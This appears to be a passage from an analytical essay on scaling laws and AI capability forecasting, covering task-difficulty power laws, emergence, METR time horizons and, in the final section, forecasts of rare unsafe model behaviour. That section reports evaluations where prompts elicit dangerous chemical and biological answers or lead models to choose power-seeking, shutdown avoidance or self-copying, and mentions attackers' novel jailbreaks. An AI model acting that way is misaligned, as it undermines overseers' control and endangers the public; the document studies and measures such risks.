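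Now average over a test whose tasks differ in difficulty. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, 1) distribution, in which the share of tasks with a success probability below x is x^a. The smaller a is, the more nearly impossible tasks there are. The density is a × p^(a−1), so the average share of unsolved tasks is

∫ (1 − p)^k × a × p^(a−1) dp = Γ(a+1) × Γ(k+1) / Γ(k+a+1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the ratio Γ(k+1)/Γ(k+a+1) is close to k^(−a), so the unsolved share is about Γ(a+1) × k^(−a). That is a power law with exponent −a, although no single task follows one.

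After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below it. The share of tasks with p below 1/k is (1/k)^a, or k^(−a).

With a = 0.5, the average is about 0.89 divided by the square root of k, and the median task has a success probability of p = 0.25.

| Attempts | Median task unsolved (p = 0.25) | Hard task unsolved (p = 0.001) | Average over all tasks |
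|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 90% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 37% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.89% |

After 1,000 attempts, tasks with p below 0.001 account for 84% of the unsolved share, though they make up only 3% of the test. The hardest tasks therefore set the slope of the average at that point, much as the top earners set much of the slope for cities. (The comparison is an inference. Neither literature draws it.)

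The power law also lasts only while there are still harder tasks for the model to solve. If no task had p below 0.01, at most 0.004% would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, far less than the 2.8% in the table. If the model could never solve 5% of the tasks, the unsolved share would level off at 5%. Forecasts of rare harmful behaviour are sensitive to the tail in the same way.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

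Real tests behave in much the same way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain an earlier finding about repeated attempts, that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. (When nearly all tasks are solved, this quantity almost equals the unsolved share. Schaeffer also led the study that distorted Chinchilla's parameter counts.)

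They used results from Pythia, an open family of language models, on 128 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics test. On each problem, the quantity fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the problems, it fell as a power law, with an exponent of −0.19 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and −0.37 for the largest (12 billion). Halving the average therefore took about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

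They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent −b after many attempts if and only if the density of success probabilities behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore measures how many nearly impossible problems a test contains for a given model. Replacing those problems changes the exponent even if the model stays the same.

The theorem applies when the success rate is close to 1, and small models may be far from that. The smallest Pythia model would solve about a quarter of the problems in 10,000 attempts by the fitted formula, compared with 87% for the largest. The smallest model's exponent probably depends on more than the extreme tail.

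Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that tests may have the right mix of difficulties because designers deliberately include a range, and because researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law. Both reasons would make the pattern less general than it looks.

A forecaster can estimate how success probabilities are distributed across problems and calculate the average curve from that distribution, instead of extending the curve directly. In simulations with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold.

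### Abrupt skills and a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that the training loss is also an average over parts that change abruptly. They suppose that a network learns separate skills or facts, called quanta, each either completely or not at all, and that it learns the most useful ones first.

The model needs one more assumption, that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law. If the quantum ranked j helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to j^(−(α+1)), then a network that has learned the first n lacks all the later ones. Adding up their shares gives

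reducible loss ∝ n^(−α)

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. The rarest quantum it can learn from D examples then makes up a share of the data proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

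Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to show that a smooth average can hide sudden changes in its parts. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring the network to compute whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, at a certain network size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted.

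The evidence from real language is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that random variation between training runs could have produced some of the jumps.

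"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tries to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the measured loss exponent of 0.083 implies −1.083. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and counts this as rough agreement. But an exponent of −1.24 would imply a loss exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured one, so a test this imprecise could hardly have failed.

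The data exponent gives a sharper test of the model, which predicts a value of α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent. This is always smaller than α, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. The replication of the Chinchilla fit found a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent was 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the quanta but has networks learn them gradually and in parallel, which would make each part smoother too.

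In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of current language models determine the exponents, rather than the frequencies of skills. They predict that loss falls as training time to the power −1/3, because of the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities, and in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth. At the best ratio of width to depth, the exponent for parameters is also −1/3. The training data would then mostly affect the prefactors.

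One third is close to both exponents in the Chinchilla replication. Liu and Gore also find that the formula fits the Farseer runs, but that is weak support, since adding one constant to the formula halved the parameter exponent there. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, the loss exponent doesn't show how common different skills are, and a smooth loss curve is not evidence for or against sudden gains in individual skills.

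### Are emergent abilities an artefact of the metric?

This matters for forecasting AI because some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than chance while larger ones succeed, a pattern they called emergence. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps are an artefact of how researchers score the answers.

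Scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. As models grow, their accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80%, then 95%, then 99%. If errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 60%, then 90%.

The jump in the strict score still matters to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But the jump is easier to forecast, because a developer can follow the accuracy per token in small models and calculate when the strict score will start to rise.

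Averaging over tasks can make sudden gains look gradual, which is the opposite of what strict scoring does. In the artificial problem with 500 subtasks, someone who saw only the average would have concluded that nothing emerged. Composite leaderboard scores can hide jumps in the same way. In the quantization model, scores on a test improve abruptly if the test requires one quantum, or several that networks learn at about the same network size, and gradually if it requires many that they learn at different sizes.

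Later work partly supports both sides. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the metric sometimes removes a jump, but other jumps persist. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Small-Scale Experiments*, which contains the most recent review of the evidence.

The 2026 paper also cites research showing that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. A skill that seems to appear at a certain size would actually appear at a certain loss, and a developer could predict when a new model will reach that loss. But this works only for skills that some earlier model has already acquired, because nobody has measured the loss at which other skills appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often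 a skill would help to predict the training text, but that requires identifying the skill and its uses first.

### Why two studies of downstream tasks disagree

Emergence is one of several ways that performance on a downstream task, a test of what a trained model can do, may fail to follow a simple law. Two studies published in 2025 give nearly opposite impressions of how common such failures are.

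Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from the 104-model study that had reported reliable scaling. As the models' loss fell, scores improved predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

The trends also depended on the setup. When loss was measured on the text collection C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and at least three showed a different pattern there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second. One known difference is that the first study used fewer answer choices.

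Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are much more optimistic. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy on 12 well-known tests directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. They fitted A and α for each test to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

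In a separate comparison, the two-step method used for model ladders, which predicts loss first and then accuracy, had an average error of over 4 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step that grow in the second. The two-step method often fitted the smaller runs very well but still gave worse forecasts than the direct law.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and classed S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues' formula describes an S-shaped curve, so some tasks that fail the first standard might pass the second.

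The range of models matters at least as much. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they tested their forecasts, because those results are noisy. That is reasonable for predicting how a score will continue to rise, but it removes the part of the curve where an ability first appears. The smallest model in the older study had 11 million parameters, and many of its models probably scored near chance on the harder tasks. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

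The Apple runs also varied much less in other ways. The main fits used one recipe, one data mixture and 20 tokens per parameter, while the older study trained on three text collections and varied the amount of training. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular tests, while the 46 tasks include some from BIG-bench, a large and mixed collection. Krajewski and colleagues warn that scores on such mixed collections can improve in steps.

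Poorly tuned small models may have added to the irregularity. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many settings, such as learning rates. They couldn't see any scaling law for the loss with only 4 or 16 settings at each size, but with 256 the law was accurate. Small models were harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues didn't test whether better tuning would also make downstream scores more regular, but noise in the loss would presumably carry over to those scores.

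These papers don't show how much each difference contributes. One way to find out is to fit the S-shaped formula to the 46 tasks, first with all the models and then without the models that score near chance.

The two results are compatible if we take the direct law to predict only scores on a known test, for a fixed recipe and data mixture, once models have begun to succeed, and at less than ten times the compute. Much longer extrapolations have less support. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits to the losses in the Apple ladder diverge widely at 300 times the compute, even though those losses are less noisy than test scores.

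The law also describes a test as a whole, since an accuracy score is an average over questions. Krajewski and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the difficulties of individual questions produce the curve. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which found that performance on single programming problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

The training data can also determine whether there is a trend to extrapolate. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a dataset of general web text, eight tests still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. No one could have predicted from those runs alone how much compute it would take for those scores to rise, or whether more compute would help at all without different data.

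## How do the choice of task and unit change capability forecasts?

A scaling law that predicts accuracy on a known test stops being useful once models answer nearly every question. Forecasters who want to know when AI could do a month's work need a measure with no maximum score, and most use the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

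### From timed people to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

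Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

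Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to them. The slope gives the doubling time. Like other trends over release dates, this one doesn't separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better training recipes.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

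### New tasks, faster growth

In January 2026, METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228 and called the new set Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of the 31.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new |
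|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

The estimated trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Estimated growth since 2024 rose from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. Not all of that increase comes from the tasks, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

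The trend steepened because the measured horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. As with city boundaries, a uniform change, such as every horizon rising by half, would have left the doubling time the same. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of changing the task set without rigid selection criteria.

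The choice of starting date matters even more than the choice of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who believes that progress has sped up for good will use the 135-day figure, but will prefer the 210-day figure if the speedup looks temporary.

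A few tasks can also greatly change a single model's estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, but there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. In a research note from March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

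### Which forecast was right?

By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

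A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is almost the same as the estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. This doesn't establish that progress slowed during 2026, because the tasks changed again.

The changes also make old forecasts hard to score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that the forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. On the November tasks, the January forecast looks nearly right and the revision far too high. But Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the older set, which could no longer measure such long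 horizons.

The update also covers work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and on evaluation design METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Doubling times can't be calculated from grades like these, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

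### Errors of level and errors of slope

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people's times vary widely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

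Some known corrections raise the level of the horizons and others lower it. METR leaves people's failed attempts out of its average, and counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. METR tried to correct for this in a March note and got horizons about 30% lower for the best models, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

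An error in the level of the horizon has a fairly small effect on forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts every date by about four months. An error in the doubling time accumulates with each further doubling. The table shows the wait from a horizon of 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). These calculations only illustrate the arithmetic.

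| Assumption | Months until 167 hours | Months until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 109 days | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| The same, but true horizon 2.3 times shorter | 13.7 | 26.5 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 7.7 | 18.2 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 16.9 | 40.0 |

Over the shorter span, the error in level matters more than the choice between doubling times of 89 and 109 days. By 2,000 hours the two effects are about equal, and beyond that the choice of doubling time matters more. A return to the long-run doubling time of 196 days would matter far more than either.

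The choice of success rate shifts a forecast by a constant factor if the 50% and 80% horizons grow equally fast, as METR finds they roughly do. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so a user who needs 80% reliability would wait about a year longer for the same horizon.

Some errors that seem to affect only the level of a trend also change its slope. METR's logistic curve is sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the results so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35% but generally affect older models less. If such a correction grew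 steadily from zero to 35% over two years, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.0 months.

ErnestScribbler points out another possible error in the slope, which the published data can't test. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. If a task that is really ten times as long as another appears only eight times as long, and this holds at every length, the logarithmic scale shrinks by about 10%. The true doubling time is then about 10% shorter than the measured one. The points would still lie on a straight line, as they did when Schaeffer and colleagues stretched the parameter counts of language models.

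### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Even exact human times might be a poor measure of how hard tasks are for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve that could rise at different rates but never fall, and used the same curve for all models.

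Difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did.

Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by one unit each time task length doubles above 30 minutes, but by only 0.2 units below. A tenfold increase in the horizon then requires 3.3 units of improvement in the upper range and 0.7 in the lower. If models improve at a constant rate, their horizons grow five times as fast below 30 minutes as above. Someone tracking only the horizon would see a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though the models' rate of improvement had not changed.

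The best models of 2024 had horizons in or near that flat stretch. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of between 5 and 10 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from the shape of the scale, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The shape of the scale can't explain all of that growth, because the horizon also grew quickly above the flat stretch, from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 3.7 months.

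*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a Celsius thermometer does for warmth. Without equal units, the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially has no clear meaning, because a different scale could turn the same progress into a straight line. This objection weakens the inference from a steady doubling time to steady improvement in the underlying ability. It doesn't rule out forecasts of when AI will complete tasks that take people a month, because those need only the horizon and not a theory of capability.

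The unit may also lose its meaning for very long tasks. METR counts a task only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Treating them as one long task would be like treating two distant towns as one large city. Cotra notes that people can rarely divide an hour's debugging but nearly always divide a year's project. If such projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a group of agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project. A colleague has proposed measuring how long a large team of people would need instead of one person. That would change the unit, so the extrapolation from 27 hours to 2,000 would have to start again.

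### A ceiling that did not hold

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the exponential trend itself. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025, and found that the curve was steepest on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues used a curve that reaches half its final height at its steepest point, which they placed in June 2025. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The fitted curve must have been between these values in June, so its ceiling was about 3 to 4.6 hours. They published the paper in February 2026, the same month Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and the models tested in November are far above it.

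The fitting rule helps to explain the failure. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm. Without the logarithm, an error of a few minutes is trivial for GPT-5 but larger than the earliest models' horizons, so the fitted curve depended mainly on the recent models. Urban scaling researchers had the same problem with assumptions about noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the two fits aren't directly comparable, and they wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

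They proposed a second model, which multiplies a base capability by the gains from training models to reason. Each part follows its own S-shaped curve, and the reasoning curve is steepest on 6 June 2026. This model is harder to reject because, even if base capability has levelled off, the horizon can still nearly double after that date. A doubling takes only 3.6 months at METR's rate, so a few more months of growth wouldn't refute the model.

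Their most durable point is a proof that a product of S-shaped curves, each rising a little later than the one before, grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off only after the last rise. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on a series of separate breakthroughs. The 2007 model of city growth similarly assumed that only repeated innovations could prevent a collapse.

### An index without hours

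Forecasters can combine many benchmarks to avoid relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index is based on the common capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can include more kinds of test than the time horizon because it isn't tied to an outside unit. But without such a unit, a ten-point gain doesn't translate directly into an amount of work.

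Forecasters who combine benchmarks into an index must still decide which models should count as data points. METR used AECI, an index of this kind for Anthropic's models, in its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully examine the case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

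dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different sets of models and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A single line through all the models makes the jump part of the slope. This matters for forecasts because a new size of model raises the level once, while faster research would keep raising it. METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the data, and dprkay's fit is consistent with that, since it also includes a steeper slope.

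The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve models' performance there. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

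OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on work delegated by the company's own researchers. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

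A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, around a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Naam, a critic of fast-takeoff forecasts, compared internal results at OpenAI and Google with horizons predicted from the Epoch index. At 80% success, the predictions for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the prediction was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes.

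Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If the internal horizon grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 18 months, but if it grows more slowly, the delay increases with every doubling.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. This has some force against the largest ratios. The index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, while METR's own tests gave a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. If the 80% horizon is again about a tenth of the 50% one, METR's figure would be 2.7 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's internal horizon instead of 133 times. Much of the largest gap would then be between the extrapolation and METR's measurements rather than between benchmarks and real work.

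Another objection is that Anthropic, which has released less detailed data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead might explain why the gap is larger for the best available model, but not why the gap is 33 when Naam compares the same models.

The objection about impossible tasks may be the most important. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a problem they have misdiagnosed. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the β of 0.6 used above, the horizon at 94% is a tenth of the horizon at 80%. The impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of Naam's gap at 80%, but hardly any of the tenfold gap at 50%. If more than a fifth of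 tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. We don't know how common impossible tasks are at OpenAI or Google.

Other differences probably account for some of the gap at 50%. METR times people who are new to a project, so one of its two-hour tasks might take an experienced employee much less time. The same AI would then have a shorter horizon when measured in employees' hours. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. These are weaknesses in the agents themselves. Newsroom America says people still disagree about how to interpret the gap.

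The evidence on growth is thin because four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate, and the tasks may have changed during that time. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI said that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers delegate harder work whenever agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. For example, agents that succeed on 79% of easy jobs and 25% of hard ones complete 68% when a fifth of the jobs are hard, but only 52% when half are.

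Internal figures can also use different units. Fortune (2026) reported from the September data that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. Those hours are the agents' working time, whereas METR measures tasks by how long they take humans and doesn't let people help the agents. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's September success-rate charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the rates too high or too low.

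OpenAI or Google could test Naam's claim about growth by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, removing the impossible ones, and running each new model on the rest. They could also time some of their employees on METR's tasks, which would show how much of the gap comes from measuring human time in two ways.

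## Which safety extrapolations rest on the same assumptions?

Judging whether an AI system is safe also involves extrapolation. Developers test a model on a few thousand queries, then release it to users who send billions. They test a single agent, but customers run teams of agents. European regulators use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, sometimes before anyone can test them.

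### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test with a thousand queries will almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurs. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because one refused query may have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a bad answer and another a one-in-a-hundred chance.

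Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from a few extreme queries, so the method extrapolates only the top of the distribution. Write p(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log p(n) = K × n^(−c)

This is a power law in the number of queries, and they fit its two constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. They assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to a transformed version of the probabilities.

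Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in queries then lowers it by another third.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
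| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

If the exponent c were a third smaller or larger, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.5% or 4.4%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000.

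The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their forecast and true probabilities were presumably both tiny, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on the choice of curve. Jones and colleagues also fitted a lognormal curve to all the test queries. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. Ordinary queries mostly determine the lognormal fit, much as small towns mostly determine a least-squares line across cities.

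They then changed the unit from the query to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. They forecast how often any of up to 90,000 prompts would make a model choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

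### When users send different queries

The method assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it.

Suppose one real query in 10,000 comes from an attacker with a new technique that works one time in ten. A test of 1,000 queries, even if drawn at random from real traffic, has a 90% chance of including no such queries. In that case, the ten highest probabilities contain no information about the technique. A million real queries would include about 100 attacks, of which about ten would succeed, even if the forecast was accurate for everyone else. A larger test doesn't help if its queries come from a source without such attacks.

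Deployments are also much larger than the experiments, which covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders. Jones and colleagues say this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, since a bend anywhere in the additional three orders would make the forecast wrong.

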